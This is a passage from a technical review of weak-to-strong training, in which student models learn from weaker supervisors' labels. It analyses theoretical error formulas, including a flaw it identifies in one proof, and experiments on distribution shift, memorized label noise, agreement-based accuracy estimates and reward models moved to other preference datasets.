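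The excess error is the average squared error minus the part that comes from random noise in the test labels, which no model can avoid. Theorem 1 gives it for the supervisor, and Theorem 2 for the student:

supervisor's excess error = c · [p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² · ‖μ_T‖²/σ²]

student's excess error = c · [p_TS + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ) · μ_T + (η_t − η_u) · Ξμ_S‖²/σ² + r]

Here the subscript T stands for "teacher", the paper's word for the supervisor, and S for "student".

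- c is the variance of the label noise times the number of core features per labelled image. It scales both errors.
- p_T is the number of weights the supervisor estimates for each core feature: one for the feature alone and one for its combination with each group feature. Each extra weight lets in more label noise.
- μ_T is the separation between the two groups in the supervisor's group features, and σ² is the variance of a group feature within a group. D is short for ‖μ_T‖²/σ².
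- Ξ measures how similar the two models' group features are, and is zero if they have nothing in common. μ_S is the separation between the groups in the student's features.
- p_TS measures how much of the supervisor's label noise reaches the student. It is never larger than p_T, and equals 1 if Ξ is zero.
- r is a remainder that vanishes as the number of unlabelled images grows.

The supervisor's error therefore comes from label noise and from the difference between its training images and the test images. Label noise adds at most the same amount to the student's error. The student's error also comes from the difference between its training images and the supervisor's and, if the two models represent backgrounds similarly, from the difference between its training images and the test images.

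### The same supervisor with two different students

Suppose half the test images and 40% of the supervisor's images belong to the minority group. The two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, so Ξ is zero. Let p_T be 2 and D be 20, with unlimited unlabelled images. In units of c, the excess errors are

- supervisor: 2 + 0.1² × 20 = 2.2
- student with 10% minority images: 1 + 0.3² × 20 = 2.8
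- student with 40% minority images: 1 + 0² × 20 = 1.0

The supervisor is the same in both cases, but one student has less than half the supervisor's error and the other has more error than the supervisor. A student given the same mix as the test set, 50%, has an error of 1.2, so matching the supervisor's data is slightly better than matching the test data.

The student with 10% minority images does worse than its supervisor whenever

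1 + 0.09D > p_T + 0.01D, or D > 12.5 · (p_T − 1)

With p_T = 2 the threshold is 12.5, well below the 20 in the example.

The best mix of groups in the student's data changes if the two models represent backgrounds similarly. In one set of simulations by Liu and colleagues, 10% of the supervisor's images and half of the test images belonged to the minority group. The best minority share in the student's data rose from 10% to 34% as the student's features separated the two groups more clearly.

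### Why more unlabelled images do not help

The supervisor estimates how strongly a hump counts towards "camel", and lets this weight vary with the background. The correct weight is the same for every background, but noise in the labels makes the supervisor's estimate change with the background. Like any line fitted to noisy data, the estimate is most accurate at the average of the data and gets less accurate further away.

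If the student's group features are unrelated to the supervisor's, the student can't reproduce the tilt. It learns a single weight for the hump, equal to the height of the supervisor's line at the average background of the student's images. When both models have the same mix of images, this is the line's most accurate point. When only 10% of the student's images belong to the minority group, the student copies a less accurate point. More images from the same mix help it estimate the line's height there but don't correct the supervisor's error at that point.

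More unlabelled data helps little because the remainder r is already small. Suppose there are 2,048 core features, as in the simulations, the student estimates two weights for each, and the group features don't separate the groups. Then r is 0.08 with 51,200 unlabelled images and 0.01 with 409,600. Eight times as much data reduces the student's error only from 2.88 to 2.81, and no amount of data can bring it below 2.8.

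More labelled images for the supervisor reduce c, which shrinks both errors in proportion, so the student's error stays 27% higher than its supervisor's. Adding unlabelled minority images until they make up 40% of the student's data would solve the problem. This requires knowing which backgrounds are unusual, but not the images' correct labels.

### A problem with the formulas

Theorem 1 gives inconsistent error values. A balanced test set is half majority and half minority images, so the supervisor's error on it must be the average of its errors on the two groups. In the example, the formula gives 2 + 0.4² × 20 = 5.2 for majority images alone and 2 + 0.6² × 20 = 9.2 for minority images alone. The average is 7.2, but the formula gives 2.2 for the balanced set.

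The mistake is in a step of the proof that calculates how much the group features vary. It includes the variation within each group but omits the variation between the groups. The published formulas are correct if all the backgrounds form a single cloud whose centre moves as the minority fraction changes, as if the photographer were gradually walking from pasture into desert. They are wrong for two separate groups. (The simulations agree with the published formulas, presumably because the simulated backgrounds also formed a single cloud.)

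The missing term is easy to restore when the student's features carry no information about the group. Restoring it divides the student's mismatch penalty, (η_u − η_ℓ)² · D, by 1 + η_ℓ(1 − η_ℓ) · D. This divisor is 5.8 in the example. The supervisor's error also changes.

| Excess error, in units of c | Single moving cloud (published) | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 2.20 | 2.07 |
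| Student, 10% minority images | 2.80 | 1.31 |
| Student, 40% minority images | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Student, 50% minority images | 1.20 | 1.03 |

With two groups, a mismatch still makes the student worse, but not worse than its supervisor, and the threshold of 12.5(p_T − 1) no longer applies. On a balanced test set, the student outperforms its supervisor for any minority shares up to one half.

The student can still do worse than the supervisor on other test sets. Suppose the minority group makes up 5% of the supervisor's images and 5% of the test images, but the student's images are balanced. The supervisor's error is then 2.0 and the student's is 3.08. The basic warning about mismatched data therefore still holds after the correction, although the published formulas overstate the danger and are partly wrong about where it occurs.

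### Tests on birds, faces and objects

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets. Waterbirds contains waterbirds and landbirds to be told apart, most of them pictured in their usual habitat. BFFHQ is a set of faces in which age is correlated with gender. ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object on backgrounds that are either typical or random. BG-COCO, which the team created, has cats that are mostly indoors and dogs that are mostly outdoors.

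The team formed ten supervisor–student pairs from five pretrained image models. They trained only the models' last layers and measured accuracy on balanced test images. The supervisor learned from balanced data in one experiment and from the original, unbalanced data in the other. In both, the team kept the supervisor fixed and raised the minority share of the student's images, so any change in the student's gain over its supervisor came from the student's own accuracy.

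| Dataset | Minority share in the original data | Balanced supervisor: pairs whose student improved | Unbalanced supervisor: pairs whose student got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The results for balanced supervisors are unsurprising, since a higher minority share also made the student's images more like the test images. The results for unbalanced supervisors are better evidence for the theory. Balancing the student's images brought them closer to the test set but further from the supervisor's training data, and average accuracy fell in 32 of 40 cases. Even worst-group accuracy fell in 22 of 30 cases (ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group). The ten pairs share five models, so these cases are far from independent.

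Both versions of the formulas predict this pattern, but it also has a simpler explanation. A supervisor that has seen few waterbirds on land may label them "landbird". These labels do little damage if the student's images include few such birds, but if half the images have unusual backgrounds, many examples teach the student to classify by background. *Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier* (2022) reports a similar effect for rare classes. A model's labels for unlabelled images became more biased as the class frequencies in the labelled and unlabelled data diverged.

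### Errors that the theory leaves out

In the theory, a supervisor with unlimited labelled data would be right on every background, so all its mistakes come from noisy labels and a shortage of data. In *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk on this work, Lei says a student might beat its supervisor either because it knows things the supervisor doesn't or because it uses the same knowledge more efficiently. The formulas cover only the second reason, so they don't describe a radiologist who could never learn to tell the bright band from a lesion, however many correct labels they had.

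Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, found that accurate supervisors can produce poor students. This conflicts with another implication of the theory, that a perfect supervisor produces a perfect student whatever the mix of images, given enough of them. Their supervisors were large image models that recognised five kinds of wading bird with at least 97% accuracy. The team pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of each training image, with a different digit for each kind of bird, and trained smaller students to match the supervisors' outputs. On test images with random digits, where guessing would give 20%, the three students scored 46%, 32% and 24%, compared with 90% to 92% when there were no digits.

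These students failed, even though the supervisors' labels were almost all correct, because the digit was an easier cue than the bird and no training image showed the two in conflict. Training students to match the supervisors' internal representations as well as their outputs, with a method called SubDistill, raised the scores to 86%, 67% and 58%.

The assumption of fixed features is another limit. Liu and colleagues couldn't test it in their experiments, because there too they trained only the last layer. When a student can also change its features, the length of training may matter. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a two-layer network that learns from a linear supervisor. With plentiful data, the student corrected its supervisor's labels early in training, but further training could make the student worse. Liu and colleagues' formulas describe only the end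 of training, so they can't show such a rise and fall. They also assume that the core features follow a normal distribution and are independent of the group features, which may not be true of real photographs.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the minority images. Unlike RAVEN, it also works with a single supervisor:

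1. Train the student on the supervisor's labels as usual.
2. Keep the images about which the student is most confident, for example the top 40%.
3. Retrain the student on the supervisor's labels for these images, with a loss that limits the influence of labels the student finds very unlikely.

The loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label and q is between 0 and 1. If p is 1% and q is 0.7, this loss is 1.4, compared with 4.6 for the usual cross-entropy loss. A wrong label to which the student already gives a low probability therefore has less effect.

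When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data and the student's images were balanced, the images with high-confidence labels came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of those labels were correct. Selecting these images made the student's data more like the supervisor's, which should help according to the theory, but it also removed many wrong labels. Either change could explain the method's success.

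The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of mismatch. The mean improvement was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. These figures are relative, so a 7% improvement on an accuracy of 80% is 5.6 percentage points. For the worst group in Waterbirds, the mean improvement was 32% when the supervisor's data were unbalanced and 10% when the student's data were.

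The choice of images mattered most when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data. On Waterbirds, using all the images instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while going back to the usual loss function lowered it by 2.4. When the supervisor's data were balanced and the student's were not, the same changes lowered it by 3.6 and 5.2 points.

The method may need more information than it appears to. The team tuned the share of images and the value of q by trying several settings. When the supervisor's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, they considered only shares of 60% or less. Someone who doesn't know which data set is unbalanced wouldn't know to set this limit. The method also can't remove a mistake the student has learned to make confidently.

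### Earlier evidence from distillation

In knowledge distillation, a student learns from the outputs of a model that is usually larger and more accurate. Researchers had already found that this can harm small groups even when average accuracy improves. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) compared distilled students with otherwise identical students trained only on correct labels. On ImageNet, distillation between two networks of the same size raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst categories by 2.6 points.

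They then used a version of CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, in which the most common category had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst categories from 2.3% to 0.9%. It also hurt some groups of people when the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Overall accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

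Lukasik and colleagues traced the harm to the supervisor's confident mistakes. They sorted the 100 categories into ten sets by the supervisor's accuracy. On five sets, the supervisor on average gave a wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one, and the student generally did even worse. Rarity alone was not enough to cause harm, since distillation raised accuracy on the worst category by 4.4 points in a similarly unbalanced dataset with only ten categories.

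Their remedy was to rely less on the supervisor and more on the correct labels for categories the supervisor often got wrong. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, this raised average accuracy to 48.6% and accuracy on the ten worst categories to 4.2%, both higher than when training without a supervisor. In weak-to-strong training, the student usually has no correct labels, so this remedy is rarely available.

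Later studies disagree about how general the harm is. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested language and image models and found that students often relied more on spurious features than their supervisors did. A larger supervisor didn't reliably help and sometimes made the problem worse. But *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026), which compared speech recognition models with their distilled versions, found that the relative gaps between demographic groups narrowed in 21 of 27 comparisons and widened in only four. The overall error rate rose in all 27, so where the gaps narrowed, errors had grown proportionally less for the worst-served group than for speakers overall.

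## Random label errors combined with irrelevant features

A model that does better on data like its training data usually does better on shifted data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on the two kinds of data. On most of the shifts tested, the two accuracies rose together along a straight line. The line accounted for about 98% of the variation between models on satellite images from later years, and for more than 99% on new versions of two standard image test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same lines as deep networks. Training a model for longer or on more data changed both accuracies, but the model usually stayed on the same line.

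The classical bounds limit how far a student's target error can exceed its source error. Two students with the same source error can still have any target error within that limit, so the bounds don't predict a pattern this regular.

An overseer would like to rely on the line because correct answers are often available only for familiar inputs. The hospital could test several students on biopsied images from the old machine and pick the best, but that student may not be the best on the new machine. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, the accuracy of guessing, and 95% at a new one.

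### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Even where the line holds, the hospital needs correct answers from the new machine to find its slope and height. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks. The rate at which two networks agree also tends to follow a line from familiar to shifted data, and when it does, that line nearly coincides with the one for accuracy. Their method works as follows:

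1. Train several networks on the source and measure how often each pair agrees on source inputs and on target inputs. This needs no labels for the target.
2. Fit a line to the pairs' agreement rates, after a transformation (the probit) that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.
3. Measure each network's source accuracy with correct labels, and use the line to convert it into an estimate of target accuracy.

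For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the published slopes give a predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a new version of the test set, of 87.9% from the accuracy line and 88.6% from the agreement line. On CIFAR-10.2, another version, the figures are 83.6% and 87.6%, so the estimate from the agreement line is four points too high. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so a user could have seen from the poor fit of the agreement rates that the estimate was unreliable.

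A shared supervisor can make the method fail without triggering that warning. Suppose the hospital's students all copy the radiologist, who misreads every image with the bright band, and each student also makes random errors of its own on 1% of images. Any two students agree on about 98% of images from either machine, so the agreement line predicts no loss of accuracy. But the band is on 2% of the old machine's images and 40% of the new machine's, so the students' real accuracy falls from 97% to 60%.

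### Noise, a spurious feature and perfect fitting

A student with enough data can average out random label errors. But if the student memorizes them, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, the correlation between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution can change from positive to negative.

In their first experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's colour was correlated with the label, but less strongly in the shifted test images, which also had no label errors. They used networks of different widths and four rates of random label error, and trained each network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. At the two lower rates, networks that did better on familiar digits also did better on shifted ones, but at the two higher rates they did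 worse on shifted ones.

In the second experiment, the team fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet-pretrained networks to recognise five kinds of site, such as military facilities, in satellite images. In 90% of the training images, the site was in the region of the world assigned to its kind, which made region a spurious feature. The team also corrupted labels with probability 0.5. The shifted test images came from a later period and lacked the artificial link between region and site.

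| Change to the experiment | Correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Negative |
| No random label errors | Positive |
| Training labels not perfectly fitted | Positive but weaker |
| No link between region and site | Almost zero |

The negative correlation therefore needed all three ingredients. The third row combines networks that the team stopped early, regularized more strongly or made narrower, so it doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping. In the last row, without the spurious feature, accuracy on familiar images predicted neither better nor worse results on shifted images, so an overseer still couldn't use it to predict those results.

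An error probability of 0.5 is extreme for a human expert but not for a weak supervisor. AlexNet misclassified more than half of the shifted images in several of Jeon and colleagues' experiments, although its errors were not random.

### How memorized errors make a student fragile

When an annotator misclicks and labels a healthy scan "tumour", nothing about the tissue explains the label. A student that must fit it has to use something else, such as a pattern of bright spots in a corner. The student gives each spot only a small weight, but if it memorizes many wrong labels, it ends up relying on many spots.

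Theorem 1 of Sanyal and colleagues shows how these small weights can add up. It concerns a linear student, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total, its score, is positive. The shift changes only irrelevant features, so the correct answers stay the same. Let m be the number of irrelevant features the student uses. The theorem has three conditions:

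- The student gives each of these features a weight whose size is between τ and M, so none of the weights is negligible.
- The shift pushes the features against their weights, by at least γ on average, with larger weights counting for more.
- The student's highest positive score, C, is at most τγm, so no yes answer is too secure for the combined push to overturn.

The shift then turns any given yes into a no with probability at least

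1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = m · (τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

Here σ measures how much the push on a single feature varies. The combined push averages at least τγm, while its random variation grows only with the square root of m, so with enough irrelevant features the average almost always outweighs the variation.

Suppose the student's score adds a relevant part, which is 1 for a tumour and −1 for healthy tissue, to the brightness of 100 irrelevant spots, each weighted by 0.1 or −0.1. Each spot's brightness varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the old machine, the spots' contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5, so the student is wrong on only 2.3% of images.

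The new machine changes the brightness of each spot by an average of 0.25, always in the direction that lowers the score. That is half the spot's normal standard deviation, and a person might not notice it. The changes no longer cancel, so together they lower the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5. The average score for a tumour falls from 1 to −1.5, and the student misses nearly all tumours. If σ is 0.1, then for scans that used to score at most 2, Γ is at least 12.5 and, by the theorem, the chance of a changed answer is above 99.99%. Healthy scans already had negative scores, so the student still gets them right.

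The second condition is the weakest part of the argument. In the example, the machine happens to darken every spot with a positive weight and brighten every spot with a negative one. If each spot changed by the same amount in a random direction, the total would typically move by only 0.25, and the error rate would rise from 2.3% to about 3.7%. The team deliberately used a similarly unlucky shift in their simulations, calculating its direction from each trained model's weights. They argue that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights, and that even slight opposition is enough. However, their reversal faded as the shift approached a right angle to the weights, and with 299 irrelevant features, a random direction is typically within about three degrees of a right angle.

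A spurious feature makes the bad luck much more likely. If a student has learned to associate military facilities with one region, breaking that association shifts its scores in the wrong direction on many images. This may be why the correlation in the satellite experiment was negative with the regional association and near zero without it.

### Why more data can make things worse

At an error rate of 20%, 300 labels contain about 60 mistakes and 3,000 contain about 600. A student that fits every label has more mistakes to memorize in the larger set, though it also has more correct labels from which to learn the relevant feature. The next table compares two hypothetical students on the same two machines, with the same spots and the same unlucky shift.

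| | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the relevant feature | 0.15 | 1 |
| Irrelevant spots with a weight of ±0.1 | 4 | 100 |
| Error rate, old machine | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Tumours missed, new machine | 31% | Nearly 100% |

The second student is better on familiar images because its relevant weight has grown more than the random variation from the spots. It is worse on shifted images because the spots' combined push has grown in proportion to their number, which is faster than the relevant weight has grown.

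Sanyal and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with one relevant feature and 299 irrelevant ones. When 20% of training labels were wrong, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar inputs but lowered it on shifted ones. With correct labels, more data raised both accuracies. Stronger regularization also raised both, but with noisy labels, larger training sets still lowered accuracy on shifted inputs at every strength tested.

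Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found that more data helped in a similar simulation with noisy labels. Their test images came from the same groups as the training images, including a minority group in which the spurious feature pointed to the wrong label. The distribution of the purely irrelevant features did not change, so memorized weights on those features could still cancel out. The harm from more data in Sanyal and colleagues' simulation probably depends on a shift in the features the student used to memorize errors.

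Qiao and Low also explain why noise makes a spurious feature more attractive. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training images have the usual background for their answer and 100 don't. If all labels are correct, a student that looks only at the animal has nothing to memorize, while one that looks only at the background must memorize the 100 exceptions. If a random 20% of labels are wrong, the first student must memorize 200 images. The second must memorize 180 mislabelled images with the usual background and 80 correctly labelled exceptions, or 260 in all. (The other 20 exceptions have wrong labels that happen to fit the background.) The advantage of looking at the animal has shrunk from 100 images to 60, and at a noise rate of 40% it is only 20. In general it is

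n · (1 − γ) · (1 − 2η)

where n is the number of images, γ is now the share with the usual background, and η is the noise rate. If the background is also easier to learn, that can decide which feature the student uses.

### Telling memorized errors from systematic ones

A student that has learned a systematic error, such as misreading the band, repeats it on every new image of that kind. If it has instead memorized misclicks, it repeats them on the training images, but on new images from the old machine it may be almost as accurate as if the labels had been clean.

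The hospital can use this difference if it has biopsy results for some training images. Suppose the biopsies reveal 50 wrong labels. If the student gives the correct answer for 47 of those images, it has averaged out most of the errors. If it repeats 45 of the wrong labels, the hospital should test it on new images of the same kinds. Any mistakes that recur there are systematic, and the student probably memorized the rest.

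Good accuracy on new images of the familiar kind therefore does little to rule out memorized errors, and the danger remains until the hospital tests the student on images whose irrelevant features have changed. The HΔH-divergence covers this case, but only by allowing for every model in the class that uses such features. In the earlier example with black borders, a student was unlikely to use the border because that would have contradicted many of its labels. A student that memorizes wrong labels is more likely to use such features wherever they happen to fit those labels.

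The problem may be less severe on real data than in theory. Qiao and Low tested training methods that resist label noise on real datasets with added noise, and found no clear evidence that these methods did better than ordinary training, especially with pretrained models. They suggest that spurious features may cause less trouble in practice than in the simulations.

### Newer evidence from pretrained models

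For pretrained models, the rising line still often holds on average, but it is a poor reason to trust a model on every part of the new data. The best evidence for the line is *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which tested fine-tuned models including CLIP, which links images and text, and the language models GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Language models fine-tuned from different pretrained models fell on the same line. On questions about Reddit posts, performance estimates based on agreement were off by about 3.5% on average, compared with 19% for a method based on the models' confidence.

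However, copies of CLIP that differed only in the order of their training data agreed too much on shifted images, which made the estimates too optimistic. The estimates' average error on corrupted photographs was 37%, compared with 15% when each copy started with a different random final layer. Agreement was also unreliable for pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned. The choice of models matters for weak-to-strong training, where it would be natural to make several students from one pretrained model.

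A larger comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. It tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Agreement ranked models almost perfectly on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with a correlation of 0.99 between the predicted and true rankings. But the correlation was −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 for the group with the lowest accuracy in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, so choosing a model by agreement in those cases would have tended to select a bad one. Yu and colleagues blame spurious correlations for the failures on minority groups, because the methods worked well on subgroups without such correlations.

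The line may partly reflect how researchers build their tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would lower a model's accuracy if it used spurious features. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched such benchmarks for subsets of images on which accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data are negatively correlated. Across all the chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86, but on a subset with 77% of them it was −0.60. The search was designed to find negative correlations, but the team checked the result on models not used in the search.

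Vision-language models that had not been fine-tuned on these datasets showed no such reversal, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

Fine-tuning can still raise one of the two accuracies while lowering the other in a recent model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned vision-language versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on data with a growing share of images that contain misleading cues. Both models became more accurate on such images, including those with new kinds of misleading cue, and less accurate on ordinary images.

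These newer studies show that the line can break in pretrained models, but they did not vary the rate of random label errors. The direct evidence that memorized noise reverses the line comes from Sanyal and colleagues' image networks, which are small by current standards. The same reversal is a reasonable worry for a large language model that fits a noisy supervisor's labels perfectly, but it is not yet an established result.

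Agreement may also become harder to interpret as models improve. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that a measure of agreement between two language models rose from 0.056 for 2024 pairs to 0.178 for 2026 pairs. Agreement with human readers grew by a similar factor but remained much lower. An overseer who sees newer models agree more than older ones could mistake some of this similarity for accuracy.

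## Reward models moved to a different preference dataset

In most of the experiments so far, each input had one correct answer. Chatbot developers often need to know which of two answers people would prefer, which is less definite and may differ between groups. A student trained on one group's preferences may do badly on another group's data because it copied its supervisor's mistakes or because the second group prefers different answers.

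### How pairwise preferences train a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. People find it easier to compare responses than to score them consistently, so the training data usually consist of pairs. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt, a and b, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores r_a and r_b into a probability:

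P(a is preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the probability that the first is preferred is 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

In the weak-to-strong version, a small reward model is the supervisor. For each pair, it gives a probability q that a is better, and the student learns to match it by minimizing

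loss = −[q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)]

where p is the student's own probability. The loss is lowest when p equals q, so the student learns the supervisor's degree of confidence as well as its choices. A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response the annotators preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

### Six datasets and three measures

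Le and colleagues used six preference datasets and tested each student on the other datasets in its category, without training on any target data. The distribution shift comes after labelling, unlike in Jeon and colleagues' preference experiment.

| Dataset | Category | Where the preferences come from | Average length of preferred response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpfulness | People choosing between two responses | 56 |
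| HelpSteer3 | Helpfulness | Several people grading each pair | 389 |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | GPT-4 ratings on several criteria | 275 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmlessness | People choosing between two responses | 38 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Judgements of which response is safer | 82 |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | Several responsible-AI criteria | 47 |

Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters supervised Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion supervised Qwen3 with 8 billion. The team trained each supervisor on half of the source data with the original labels, then used it to relabel the other half for the student. The labels treated as correct are the dataset's own. Two model pairs, six sources and two targets for each source make 24 target comparisons.

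The team used three measures besides PGR, all in percentage points:

- The source gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on new pairs from the source.
- The target gain is the same difference on another dataset. If it is negative, there is a student shortfall.
- The net transfer score is the target gain minus any accuracy the student lost relative to its supervisor on the source.

### Gains on the source and on the target

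The next table shows the results that Le and colleagues emphasize and the same students' results on the other target. The plain method trains the student only on the supervisor's labels. The confidence method, from Burns and colleagues, also rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. In SEAM, the large pretrained model writes rationales based on general principles, and the small model then picks the label.

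| Method, student and source | Target | Source gain | Target gain | Net transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Qwen, Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 1.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.48 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Confidence, Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | 1.23 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| | RAIL | 1.23 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| SEAM, Llama, HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | −15.67 | 9.95 | −5.72 |
| | UltraFeedback | −15.67 | 6.25 | −9.42 |

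The PGR of 1,537.5% mentioned earlier is for the student trained with the confidence method. Its supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 89.20%, so the PGR is 1.23 divided by 0.08. The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the supervisor and the ceiling differed by only one pair. If the ceiling had got two more pairs right, the PGR would have been about 500%.

The two weak transfers in the table are also very small effects. The gain of 0.52 points on RAIL is five of 973 test pairs, and the loss of 0.39 points on Anthropic Harmless is nine of 2,298. The published standard deviations over three training runs are little help in judging such differences. No standard deviation is above 0.77 points, and about 40% are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which is odd for measured variation.

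The plain student beat its supervisor in 22 of the 24 target comparisons. Its average gain was 2.4 points on the targets and 1.2 on the sources. These experiments therefore provide little evidence that a shift after labelling causes the student to fall short.

However, a student can beat its supervisor and still do poorly. The plain Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was right on 75.7% of new HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54.4% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, not far above guessing. Its target gain was still positive because its supervisor scored 53.0% on the Anthropic Helpful pairs.

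SEAM did worse than the supervisor on the source in 10 of 12 cases, often by more than 10 points. A plausible reason is that its labels reflect general principles more than the source annotators' tastes, which would also explain why it sometimes transferred so well. The net transfer score counts the lost source accuracy as a failure, but a developer who cares only about the target might prefer the SEAM student in the table to the plain one.

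### A student trained on correct labels as the control

To find out how much of the loss on a new dataset comes from the supervisor's mistakes, one can train the same large model on the source's correct labels. Le and colleagues split the loss in this way:

loss on target = (A − B) + (B − C)

A is the accuracy on the target of a large model trained on the target's correct labels, B is that of one trained on the source's correct labels, and C is that of the student trained on the supervisor's labels. For the plain student, the total loss in accuracy (A − C) averaged 6.37 points. Of this, 5.22 points remained even with correct source labels (A − B), and the supervisor's labels added only 1.15 points (B − C).

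The published accuracies also allow a split by category:

| Average loss on the target, in points | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With correct source labels (A − B) | 8.4 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Added by the supervisor's labels (B − C) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Training on the supervisor's labels instead of correct ones lowered the student's score on the source by 1.01 points. The drop on the targets was hardly larger, and in 9 of the 24 comparisons the student trained on the supervisor's labels did better than the one trained on correct labels.

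These averages depend heavily on HelpSteer3, because the four comparisons that use it as the source account for more than half of the total drop in performance on the targets. When the Llama models were trained on HelpSteer3, the supervisor's labels lowered performance by 3.6 points on HelpSteer3 itself but by 6.6 points on Anthropic Helpful.

The low figure for harmlessness is partly due to unusual results on PKU-SafeRLHF. Llama scored 89.3% on this dataset after training on its correct labels but 96.5% after training on RAIL's. Training on the target's own labels therefore doesn't set a real upper limit on the score, and some of the losses in the average are negative. Excluding the four comparisons with PKU-SafeRLHF as the target, the average loss with correct labels is 7.4 points.

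The comparison also doesn't measure label harm, because Le and colleagues don't report how well the large models would have done if simply prompted to pick the better response.

### Fine-tuning and pretrained features

Le and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on weak labels pulls the student away from useful features it learned in pretraining and towards quirks of the source. The idea goes back to work on image models trained with correct labels. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning a whole network with training only its last layer. Averaged over their datasets, fine-tuning the whole network was more accurate on the source (85% versus 83%) but less accurate on the target (59% versus 66%).

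For example, suppose the true quality of a response is its accuracy plus its clarity, and a pretrained model already has a feature that adds the two with equal weights. The reward is this feature times a number v, which starts at 0. In the source data, responses differ only in accuracy.

1. If training changes only v, it rises to 1. The reward is then correct for clarity too, although the source data contained no information about clarity.
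2. If training changes everything at once in small steps, v rises to only 0.79, because the feature's weight on accuracy grows from 1 to 1.27 at the same time. Their product is 1, so the reward is perfect on the source.
3. The feature's weight on clarity is still 1, since nothing in the source data changes it. Multiplied by v, it gives clarity a weight of 0.79 instead of 1.

The fine-tuned model picks the wrong response in a target pair where one response is 0.9 points more accurate and the other is 1 point clearer.

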